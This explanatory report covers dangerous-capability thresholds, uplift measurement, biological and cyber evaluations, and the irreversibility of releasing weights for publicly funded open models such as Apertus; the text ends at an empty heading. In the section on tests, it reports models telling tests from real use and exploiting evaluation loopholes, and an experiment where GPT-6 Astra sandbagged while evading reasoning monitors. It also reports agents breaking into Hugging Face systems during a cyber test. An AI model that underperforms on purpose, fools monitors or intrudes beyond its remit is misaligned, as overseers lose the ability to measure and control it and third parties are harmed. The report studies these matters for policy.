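# Dangerous-Capability Thresholds and Release Decisions for Publicly Funded Open Models

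## Publicly funded open models and the problem of releasing them

A publicly funded open model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that universities, governments or groups of states fund and publish for anyone to download, run and alter. Public universities in Switzerland have released one. The European Union has supported at least two more such projects with its supercomputers, and on 2 December 2026 seven European states launched a joint laboratory that may develop more.

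These models are built for ordinary uses such as chatbots, translation, teaching and public administration. But the general abilities that let a model explain a laboratory protocol to a student or find a bug in a company's software may, at a higher level, give real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network. Some developers prepare for this by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, chosen in advance, at which they must take specified precautions. A company whose model reaches a threshold can keep the model on its own servers and control who uses it. A public institution that has promised to give its model away would have to break that promise to do the same.

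### Weights and degrees of openness

A language model is essentially a very large calculation. It takes in text as a series of numbers and combines these with billions of other numbers, called weights, to produce a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the weights over trillions of tokens of text until the predictions are good, and almost everything the finished model can do is stored in the weights. Developers state a model's size in parameters, which in practice means the number of weights.

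A set of weights is just a file. At the common precision of two bytes per number, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own or rented hardware without asking permission. They can also train it further on material of their choice, which is called fine-tuning and needs far less computing than the original training. People use most commercial models through the company's servers, where the company can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. If the company publishes the weights, it loses these controls over the published copies, and nobody can recall them.

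An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A fully open model also comes with its training data (or the means to rebuild it), code and documentation. The Swiss model Apertus is fully open. According to EPFL's launch announcement, *Apertus*, the developers published the architecture, the weights, the datasets, the training source code and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. An outside group can use these to repeat the training, or search the data to find out whether a model that did well on an exam had already seen the questions. It can also use the same method to train a new model.

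### The public labs and their projects

A public lab is an organization that builds models mainly with public money or public computing. It may be national, European or intergovernmental, and companies are nearly always involved.

Apertus is a national project, built by two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The centre contributed more than 10 million GPU-hours on its Alps supercomputer (a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one AI-training processor). That allocation also covers the partners' research on models for particular fields. The ETH Board, which oversees the two universities, and partners such as the telecommunications company Swisscom provided funding. The model comes in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, under a licence that permits commercial use. The developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens in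 more than 1,000 languages, with 40% of the data not in English. They used only publicly available data, removed personal information and respected websites' requests to opt out, even retroactively. EPFL expects later versions to gain capabilities, with possible adaptations for law, climate, health and education.

OpenEuroLLM similarly aims to produce a series of models for the official languages of the EU and some others. Its partners include a dozen universities and research organisations, from Charles University in Prague to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, and companies such as Aleph Alpha and LightOn. When the project began, ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley* named the computational linguist Jan Hajič and Peter Sarlin, co-founder of the Finnish laboratory Silo AI, as leaders and put the number of languages at 35. In December 2025 the project obtained over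 10 million GPU-hours on four supercomputers of EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme. OpenEuroLLM (2025) called this the first time an AI project had been granted strategic access to several EuroHPC centres. Its promise of openness is about as broad as the Swiss one. Its website describes the models as "truly open", including their data, documentation, training and testing code and evaluation metrics, and much of the code is already online.

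The EUROPA consortium, led by the Italian technology company Domyn, is to build a much larger model. The European Commission chose it in June 2026 through the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition opened that February for a European model of more than 400 billion parameters. The model must work in all 24 official EU languages, and the consortium will train it on EuroHPC machines. Dutch IT Channel's *EUROPA-consortium wint AI-miljoenenproject* called it a project of millions in the headline and of billions in the opening paragraph, and gave no sum. The article also reported that the model will be open source. Developers use that term for both open-weight and fully open models, so it is unclear whether the consortium will release the training data, but people will be able to download the weights in either case. There was no release date when the Commission announced its choice.

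Current AI, a non-profit launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris in early 2025, is a borderline case under the definition because it shares the purpose of the public labs but gets much of its money from private sources. France gave it 100 million euros, and its other funders include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google DeepMind and Salesforce. Total commitments had passed $400 million by July 2026, according to *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), so the French contribution is roughly a quarter of the total. The organisation hopes to mobilise $2.5 billion over five years for a "public option" for AI that is open and free to everyone. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, describes the backers as funders who expect no return.

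Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, together with the European Commission, launched the newest project, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), to pool public computing capacity with private investment, as the French presidency announced in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The private partners have committed an initial 800 million euros over five years to the non-profit laboratory, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than 1 billion euros and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. The most likely explanation for the difference seems to be that the larger sum includes public contributions.

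Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) reports a computing figure of 100 million GPU-hours a year. AI agents wrote this summary from another outlet's article, and no person read it before publication, so the figure is best taken as an order of magnitude. If the figure is right, EFAI would have about ten times as much computing each year as Apertus or OpenEuroLLM received in the grants above, though the comparison is rough because the chips differ. This is equivalent to about 11,400 processors running continuously, which is a lot for a public body, but private companies were already building clusters of more than 100,000 in early 2025.

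It is unclear whether EFAI will release its models' weights. Le Fil IA describes an open laboratory for "open research" into new architectures, such as models of the physical world, but does not mention weights. Open research does not necessarily include releasing them, since many laboratories publish their papers, methods and even code but keep all their trained models private.

The project's likely origin is a reason to leave the question open. France, Germany and the Commission had earlier planned a non-profit "Frontier AI Initiative" for early 2026. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* listed world models among that plan's early priorities, alongside physical AI and AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. The shared founders and research interest suggest that EFAI grew out of this plan. The Centre for Future Generations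 (CFG), a think tank, welcomed the earlier plan and wanted the laboratory to do security-sensitive or "dual-use" work in-house, the latter meaning work useful for both peaceful and harmful ends. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* also warned that valuable research would attract espionage and theft. An institution that followed this advice would publish some of its work and withhold the rest.

A still more ambitious idea is often called "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded together because none of them could afford its machines alone. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has called for an AI institution on the same pattern. Politicians can support the idea without agreeing on whether the institution would release its models. In some versions it is a shared public facility that trains large models and publishes them for everyone,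 while in others it is a secured laboratory. CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, from early 2025, is the most detailed design of the second kind and estimates a cost of 30 to 35 billion euros over the first three years. It proposes one track that funds open collaboration with universities and industry, and another that keeps an in-house team under tighter security, with model weights among the assets to protect.

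### Why public projects promise openness

Scientific checking is the oldest of the reasons for open release, and it requires the most material, because researchers need the data and code as well as the weights. A researcher who can only query a model on someone else's server cannot tell why it answers as it does, or whether the server ran the same model last month. EPFL presents the Apertus release as a way to make the whole training process reproducible, and OpenEuroLLM plans to share its tools, recipes and intermediate results.

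Companies have trained their models mostly on English, and Dutch IT Channel notes that the models handle the nuances of smaller European languages less well as a result. Apertus includes Romansh and Swiss German, which few companies would pay to support. Stanciuc illustrates the same gap with a farmer in rural India who speaks no English and photographs a dying plant to look it up. A public lab could serve some of these people with a good multilingual chatbot. Publishing the weights could help more of them, because a university or local firm can fine-tune the model for a language or dialect that the lab did not cover.

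Governments also want independence from American and Chinese suppliers. CFG lists data theft, restrictions on service and poor terms of trade as dangers of relying on them. A ministry that runs a model on its own machines avoids most of these. Swisscom already offers Apertus to business customers from a platform in Switzerland. But independence is a weaker reason for open release than its supporters sometimes suppose, because a capable model on a guarded server under European control would meet a European government's needs about as well as one that anyone can download. Smaller users would still depend on whoever runs the server, though that is a less serious problem.

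The last reason is the principle that the public should have a model it paid for. Joshua Tan, who leads a service that gives people outside Switzerland access to Apertus, compares public AI to "highways, water, or electricity". Bdeir compares it to the World Wide Web. A taxpayer who funds a model and is then denied access has some ground for complaint, but the principle has never been absolute. States pay for research on nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens and keep parts of it secret, and few citizens think that their taxes entitle them to the results. The comparison with highways is also weaker than it seems, because a government can close a road but cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

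### When the promise and the danger meet

Suppose a public lab has promised to release a model's weights, but after training, its testers find that the model gives a person with modest laboratory skills real help towards producing a dangerous pathogen, more than a search engine or the models already available would. If the lab publishes the weights, it keeps its promise but permanently gives that help to anyone who wants it. If it withholds them, researchers cannot check the model, small language communities cannot adapt it, and the lab breaks the commitment that won it funding.

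A company in this position loses much less by withholding the weights. Most large developers sell access to their models through their own servers, and keeping the weights private suits that business. For a lab like the one behind Apertus, openness is a large part of what distinguishes the model from commercial products that may well be stronger. Without it, the lab would have to explain why the state should have paid for the model at all. CFG argued that a non-profit laboratory would escape the commercial pressure to "release or perish". It probably would, but a public promise to publish can also push a lab to release, and may be harder to abandon than a product launch.

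The timing makes matters worse, because governments attach the promise of openness to a project when they award the money and computing, before anyone can know what the finished model will be able to do. In June 2026, for example, the Commission picked EUROPA to build an open model. Apertus's developers likewise plan to add capabilities while maintaining their standards of transparency. If a later version turns out to be good at designing virology experiments or finding ways into other people's computers, the developers will learn this after promising openness but, if they test properly, before releasing the model.

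CFG wrote in its *CERN for AI FINAL REPORT* that a laboratory should "strive for openness and transparency where responsible, and security where necessary". Under this rule, a laboratory would publish a harmless model and withhold the weights of one that could guide a novice through making a weapon. The rule doesn't settle the harder cases in between until someone decides how much dangerous capability is too much and how to measure it.

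## What the biological and cyber thresholds are and how they are measured

Companies have written most of the existing thresholds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a document that lists dangerous abilities and the precautions the company plans to take when a model acquires them. The research non-profit METR compared twelve such policies in 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). A public lab setting its own thresholds would probably start from these documents, but it would have to adapt them because the companies wrote them mainly for models that stay on their own servers.

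### Uplift and capability thresholds

Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to do harm with a model, compared with the tools they already have. For a particular task it is a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without the model)

Suppose that 2 in 100 biology graduates could complete a dangerous laboratory task with textbooks and a search engine, and that adding a model's help would raise this to 10 in 100. The uplift for that group is 8 percentage points. It might be close to zero for professional virologists, who need no help, and for people with no training, who would fail either way. A claim about uplift therefore means little unless it specifies the attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave this unstated, and proposes that they describe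 the attacker by six attributes, including prior knowledge, money and time, before testing.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. Anthropic, in its threshold for new kinds of weapons, gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. All of these baselines predate the models anyone can now download. A model released in 2027 could therefore give a novice a great deal of uplift by these definitions while adding almost nothing to what the novice could get elsewhere. To account for this, the companies separately consider marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already available, when they decide what to do about a model that has crossed a threshold.

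A benchmark score is only evidence about whether a model has reached a capability threshold. A model might correctly answer nearly every question on a virology exam and still be of little use to a novice who cannot explain why their experiments keep failing.

A compute limit is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU AI Act uses one to identify models that may need extra scrutiny. Regulators like compute limits because a developer can work out the figure before training starts. But compute is a rough guide to ability, and it may be becoming less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

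Finally, a developer can decide that a model has crossed a threshold and that the risk of releasing it is still acceptable. That judgement depends on how many people would try to misuse the model, how much damage they would do and how well the safeguards work. Anterola and colleagues put these considerations into a simple formula for each type of attack:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

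The harm due to AI is the difference between the total damage with the model and without it. In an invented example, criminals attempt an attack 1,000 times a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $5 million of damage with each success, or $100 million a year in total. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the total rises to $225 million, so the harm due to the model is $125 million.

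They then multiply the result by an exposure factor that depends on how people can access the model. The factor is 1 for a model that the public can use on the developer's server and less than 1 if only approved users can use it. For open weights it can be greater than 1, because people can copy the model, remove its safeguards and build it into automated tools. With a factor of 2, open release in the example would cause $250 million of extra harm a year.

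If open weights increase exposure, a public lab should set its thresholds lower than a company that keeps its weights private, but no one knows how much lower. Anterola and colleagues chose their exposure factors for illustration and rate the evidence for them as the weakest part of their model.

### Current biological and cyber thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold in each area, and the company was still using them in September 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which covers the company's obligations under Californian and EU law, divides the same abilities into three tiers, and the upper two closely match High and Critical. The latest versions of the other companies' documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). The table paraphrases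 the thresholds.

| Threshold | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives meaningful help to a novice with a basic technical background in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of relevant flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle with laboratory equipment and no human help | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severities in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
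| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | No threshold |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replaces scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team could develop and deploy a new weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind, tracked level | Gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that creates a material risk of significant but not severe harm | No threshold |
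| Google DeepMind, critical level | Gives the same actors uplift that adds expected harm at severe scale | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |

The companies' biology thresholds are fairly similar. OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons both concern someone with some technical training and a weapon that experts already know about. Anthropic's wording includes deploying the weapon, while OpenAI's covers only creating it, so a model that helped with creation but not deployment might cross OpenAI's threshold and not Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's levels also cover radiological and nuclear weapons.

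The differences are larger for cyber. Anthropic described a worrying level of hacking ability in an earlier version of its policy, but wrote that the exact threshold and safeguards were unclear. It then dropped the category in February 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues. It still tests for hacking ability and has restricted access to one model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of that model's hacking ability. Anthropic has therefore acted without a written threshold, but outsiders can't predict when it will do so or check whether it should have.

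OpenAI's High cyber threshold describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's cyber threshold describes the consequences. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach the first without reaching the second. Testers can check whether a model meets OpenAI's threshold by giving it a well-defended target. They need the same kind of evidence for Google DeepMind's, plus assumptions about how many attackers there are and what they would do with the model.

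In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), a critic called OpenAI's High cyber threshold vague and worried that models could greatly strengthen human hackers before they automated anything. The critic was less concerned about misuse of models on a company's server, because the company would probably notice small-scale misuse and withdraw the model before anything worse happened. This reasoning doesn't apply to open weights.

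"Severe" has no standard definition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses it for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The company's document for regulators includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. A public lab would have to choose its own threshold, and the lower one seems easier for a government body to defend.

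The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI, sets yellow and red lines. The yellow line is an early warning, and a developer whose model crosses it should strengthen safeguards and control who can use the model. If the model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, applied these lines to the models of mid-2025. They found that none had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks, but they could not rule out that most of the models had crossed it for biological and chemical risks. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these results are mainly of historical interest, but the answer is still clear for cyber and unclear for biology.

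### The precautions each threshold triggers

A model that reaches High needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI will release it, and tighter security to protect its weights from theft. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, and the *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards and security controls would be adequate.

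On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in a model called Astra. It stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began to monitor everything the model did as an agent. It had also paused some training for two weeks, partly because its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber test. The largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, the company concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

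OpenAI therefore went from "cannot rule out" to a public release in 27 days. Whether that was long enough depends on the new safeguards. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, while its predecessor refused 59%. OpenAI backs up the refusals with automated filters, account monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced cyber functions. It would lose these controls if it published the weights, and further training can often remove the refusals. A public lab that adopted the Critical threshold and published its model's weights could not use most of the precautions that go with the threshold.

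Anthropic's precautions for non-novel biological weapons likewise include filters that check users' requests and the model's answers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security for the weights. For novel weapons, the company plans protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of the policy went further by committing the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if a careful developer stops and the others do not, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may be less safe.

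Google DeepMind sets an earlier "alert threshold" to identify when a model may soon reach a critical level. Before releasing a model that has reached that level outside the company, it requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also recommends security meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminal groups from taking the model's weights. For models at the lower, tracked level, it requires an assessment of the remaining risk but no safety case.

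Google DeepMind can also make an exception and accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. But it gives no method for comparing the two, which is what a public lab would need help with. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, describes it as an improvement overall but criticises its continued reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

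### Question sets, trials and cyber ranges

Expert question sets are the cheapest way to test a model's biological ability. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, has 322 questions on practical problems in virology laboratories. Virologists who could use the internet averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. The result is striking because the questions test practical know-how that people usually learn from colleagues rather than from textbooks.

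Later results suggest that open-weight models were not far behind closed ones. Zhang describes OpenAI's own test of practical biological knowledge, which the company ran before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, and the best open and closed models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

Question sets are more useful for ruling danger out than for establishing it. A model that does badly on questions any competent adviser could answer probably can't guide a novice through the work, but a model that does well may not be able to either. OpenAI treats its automated tests in roughly this way. After a high score, it gathers further evidence, such as expert testing and outside evaluations, and then makes an overall judgement.

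A controlled trial measures uplift more directly. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups, give both the same tasks and let only one group use AI models. In the most realistic published example, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble parts of the work of making a virus. About 5% of those with AI models and 7% of those with only the internet completed the core sequence, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks.

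These results are evidence against large uplift from the models of mid-2025, but weaker evidence than they look. Only a few people in either group finished the sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The models were also more than a year old by late 2026. Such a trial takes months to run and analyse, and developers release better models in the meantime. A public lab that waited for a trial before each release would delay every release by months.

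Many developers start testing a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Each exercise is self-contained, whereas a real attack on an organisation requires many different steps in the right order.

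A cyber range tests the whole sequence in a simulated computer network, and testers record how far the model gets. The best public example imitates a company's network and has 32 steps. Folkerts and colleagues (2026) found that, with a fixed amount of compute, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for a model from August 2024 to 9.8 for one from February 2026. The best single run completed 22 steps.

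Counting the steps is important because success on the whole attack can rise suddenly. Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance of a successful attack by multiplying the chances of success at each necessary stage. A model that succeeded at each of 32 steps 90% of the time would complete the attack about 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it would complete the attack about 72% of the time. A lab that recorded only complete attacks might therefore record almost no successes until shortly before the model became dangerous.

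When a model does very well on ready-made exercises, testers have to go beyond them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than its predecessor on these as well, and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported. Experts then tested it on a well-defended browser and operating system, and it found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. This last result comes close to directly demonstrating what the Critical threshold describes. The closest equivalent in biology would be making a dangerous pathogen, which nobody should do as a test.

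### Why cyber results are more regular than biological ones

Anterola and colleagues tried to express the companies' thresholds as amounts of expected harm. They produced estimates for cyber, with large uncertainties, but concluded that the evidence on biology was too limited to support a number. For biology, the method was useful only for identifying what evidence is missing.

This is partly because a cyberattack happens entirely on computers. A simulated network can automatically record whether each step worked, and testers can reset it and rerun the model hundreds of times, changing one thing at a time. Folkerts and colleagues found that a model's performance improved steadily as they gave it more computation for each attempt, by up to 59% for a tenfold increase. Regular results like these let a lab make a reasonable forecast of what its next model will be able to do.

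In biology, a person has to carry out a model's advice in a laboratory, where experiments take days or weeks and can fail for reasons unrelated to the advice. Testers also have to use harmless substitutes for the real task. They can measure a model's knowledge quickly and often with question sets, but it is uncertain whether that knowledge leads to successful laboratory work, and a few small trials are not enough to show a trend.

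There is also much more information about the frequency and cost of cyberattacks than of biological attacks. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion of cybercrime damage worldwide each year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. That tenfold range is imprecise but provides a starting point. People reported far smaller losses to the FBI in 2024, totalling $16.6 billion across about 860,000 complaints. Serious biological attacks have been so rare that any estimate of the baseline relies on a few cases and a lot of judgement.

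A public lab therefore probably needs different rules for biological and cyber capabilities. A cyber threshold could be based on performance on a cyber range, with a safety margin based on the performance trend. A biological threshold will have to depend much more on what experts cannot rule out, which can lead to too much caution or too little.

### False alarms, missed dangers and models that recognise tests

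A false alarm occurs when a model seems to have crossed a threshold but would give attackers little real help. This can happen when test questions were in the training data or when tests leave out the difficult practical parts of a task. Developers also accept some false alarms deliberately. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It did this in July 2025, when it rated ChatGPT Agent High in biology. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because testing could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices.

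This policy is sensible for a company that runs its model on its own servers behind safeguards, since a false alarm creates some extra work and annoys some customers. OpenAI, for example, expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work. The same policy would be a much greater burden on a public lab, which might have to withhold the weights of a harmless model.

A promise to publish only models for which dangerous capabilities can be ruled out will become more restrictive if ruling them out becomes harder. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction, and that it warned that a clear answer on the next threshold might soon be impossible. A public lab that had made such a promise might then be unable to publish any highly capable model. That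 might be the right outcome, but a government should understand this possibility before it commits a lab to the promise.

Missing a danger is worse with open weights, because the lab cannot correct the mistake. Tests probably miss dangers most often because the testers did not try hard enough. A model may fail with a simple prompt but succeed with better tools, more computing power or a skilled user. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Google DeepMind warns that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than the developer did. A lab that plans to publish weights also has to consider versions that others could produce by training the model further. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous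 but not that it is safe, and that he did not expect more investment to fix this soon.

Models can now also make the tests less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that models were more often distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. The most worrying possibility is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes experiments in which the company pushed the model to evade monitors that read its written reasoning. Astra was able to underperform without the monitors noticing.

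This does not show that Astra hid any ability in its real tests. OpenAI had set out to make it evade detection, and otherwise found it better than its predecessor at respecting restrictions. But a low score from a model that can evade detection is less reassuring than one from an older model without that ability. The *Preparedness Framework* offers two responses: find a testing method that overcomes the sandbagging, or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability. The second is always possible but produces more false alarms.

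### Where closed and open-weight models stand

At least one closed model has crossed the highest published cyber threshold. OpenAI released its first model rated High for cyber capability in February 2026 and its first rated Critical about seven months later, in September. It had a model rated High in biology more than a year earlier.

Where open-weight models stand is less clear, partly because their developers publish less about dangerous abilities and estimates go out of date quickly. According to Zhang, Chinese companies had released open-weight models by early 2026 that matched or beat the best closed models on some tests of reasoning and web search. But he also cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models are six months to a year behind in overall ability.

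If that lag still holds and also applies to hacking, somebody will release an open-weight model comparable to OpenAI's first High model by about February 2027, and may already have done so. One comparable to Astra would follow between March and September 2027. These dates are rough. The lag could be longer for hacking, which may benefit from specialised training that developers of open models have not done. It could also be shorter, as it was on OpenAI's test of practical biology, where gpt-oss-120b nearly equalled a closed model less than four months older.

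### Evidence of actual misuse

Attackers are already using AI models, including open ones, for cyberattacks. Drawing on companies' security analyses, Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI tools in their operations. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks between September and late November 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with other models they accessed through illicit resellers.

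The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The attacks look more like the harm covered by OpenAI's High threshold, where automation increases the volume of familiar attacks, than the new kinds of attack covered by its Critical threshold. Some attackers bought access to the models they used, so keeping a model on a server does not prevent misuse.

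It is hard to tell how much of the increase is due to open models. OpenAI and Anthropic examine their own records and publish what they find, but nobody has such records for a model that an attacker runs on a private machine. The published cases therefore probably understate open models' share.

In biology there is no comparable record of attacks. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, October 2026) treated a major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack with AI as a future event, and made nine predictions about how the first one might happen. The lack of biological attacks is only weak evidence that models are harmless here. Such attacks were very rare before AI, so several years without one would be likely even if models had made them considerably easier.

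## Why a release of weights cannot be undone

A lab that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, because anyone may have copied the file and stored it privately. Few people dispute this, but there is much more disagreement about how far it should count against a release. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.), which drew on advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, treats weight releases as irreversible but also describes them as valuable for research and for poorer regions.

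### What the lab can no longer do

Zhang points out that a developer hosting its own model can watch for misuse, close accounts, change the safety filters or shut the model down. It can do none of these things with copies that other people hold.

Even a quick recall can fail. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then, several people had downloaded it and re-uploaded it elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Nothing suggests this model was dangerous, but the same thing would probably have happened with a dangerous one.

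Websites that host models can remove them, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but removal does little to stop organised users. When the website Civitai announced a ban on image models that imitate real people, its users saved more than 5,000 of them and moved them to Hugging Face, a widely used model-sharing site, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. It later took down one that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks but left many others online, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Even if every site cooperated, or the European Commission ordered a recall, copies on private machines would remain.

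Once a lab releases a model's weights, it also can no longer monitor how people use them. The US telecommunications agency NTIA noted in *Public Safety* in 2024 that it is hard to see what people do with a modified model unless they publish it. A mistaken release is therefore harder to discover as well as to correct. A public lab might first hear of an attack from a police report or a news story.

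The provider of a hosted model can cut off its users. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. No government could disable the copies of Apertus that people have already downloaded.

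For many users, the permanence of a release is an advantage. A European ministry that relied on Fable 5 lost it overnight because of a decision in Washington, while one that ran downloaded weights would have kept working. Public models can give governments the independence they want partly because the developer can't withdraw them. But this also means the developer can't withdraw the same weights from criminals.

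Finally, the lab can't force anyone to install a correction. Bengio and colleagues note that a company can fix a hosted model for everyone at once, while people who run an open-weight model may ignore an update, and developers who have built products on the model inherit its flaws. Most honest users will probably install a corrected version if the lab publishes one, so corrections are fairly useful against accidents. But an attacker who wants the dangerous version will keep it.

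### How the danger can grow after release

After a model is released, people can make it more capable without changing its weights, by giving it better tools or letting it do more computation before it answers. Folkerts and colleagues measured steady gains from extra computation in simulated cyberattacks. Those gains apply to a model that is already public, and computation tends to get cheaper. A model that is safely below a cyber threshold when its developers test it could therefore cross the threshold a year later.

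Running a model can already be very cheap. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's estimates of the cost of one long attempt at a simulated cyberattack: about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. At these advertised prices, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the cheapest model for the price of one with the most expensive. The models differ in ability, however, so a $1.19 attempt may not achieve the same result as an $85 one.

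Further training can also add abilities that the original developers left out. NTIA cites Evo, a model of DNA sequences. Within a month of its release, someone had trained it further on data about the protein shells of a family of viruses that infect humans. These viruses are not known to cause disease, and gene therapy uses them, so this was not a step towards a weapon. But it shows how quickly others can extend a model into an area its developers may have avoided.

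If a hosted model becomes more dangerous in these ways, the company that runs it can test it again and restrict it. A public lab could also retest its published model, but if the results were bad it could do little more than warn people.

### The argument for keeping the option open

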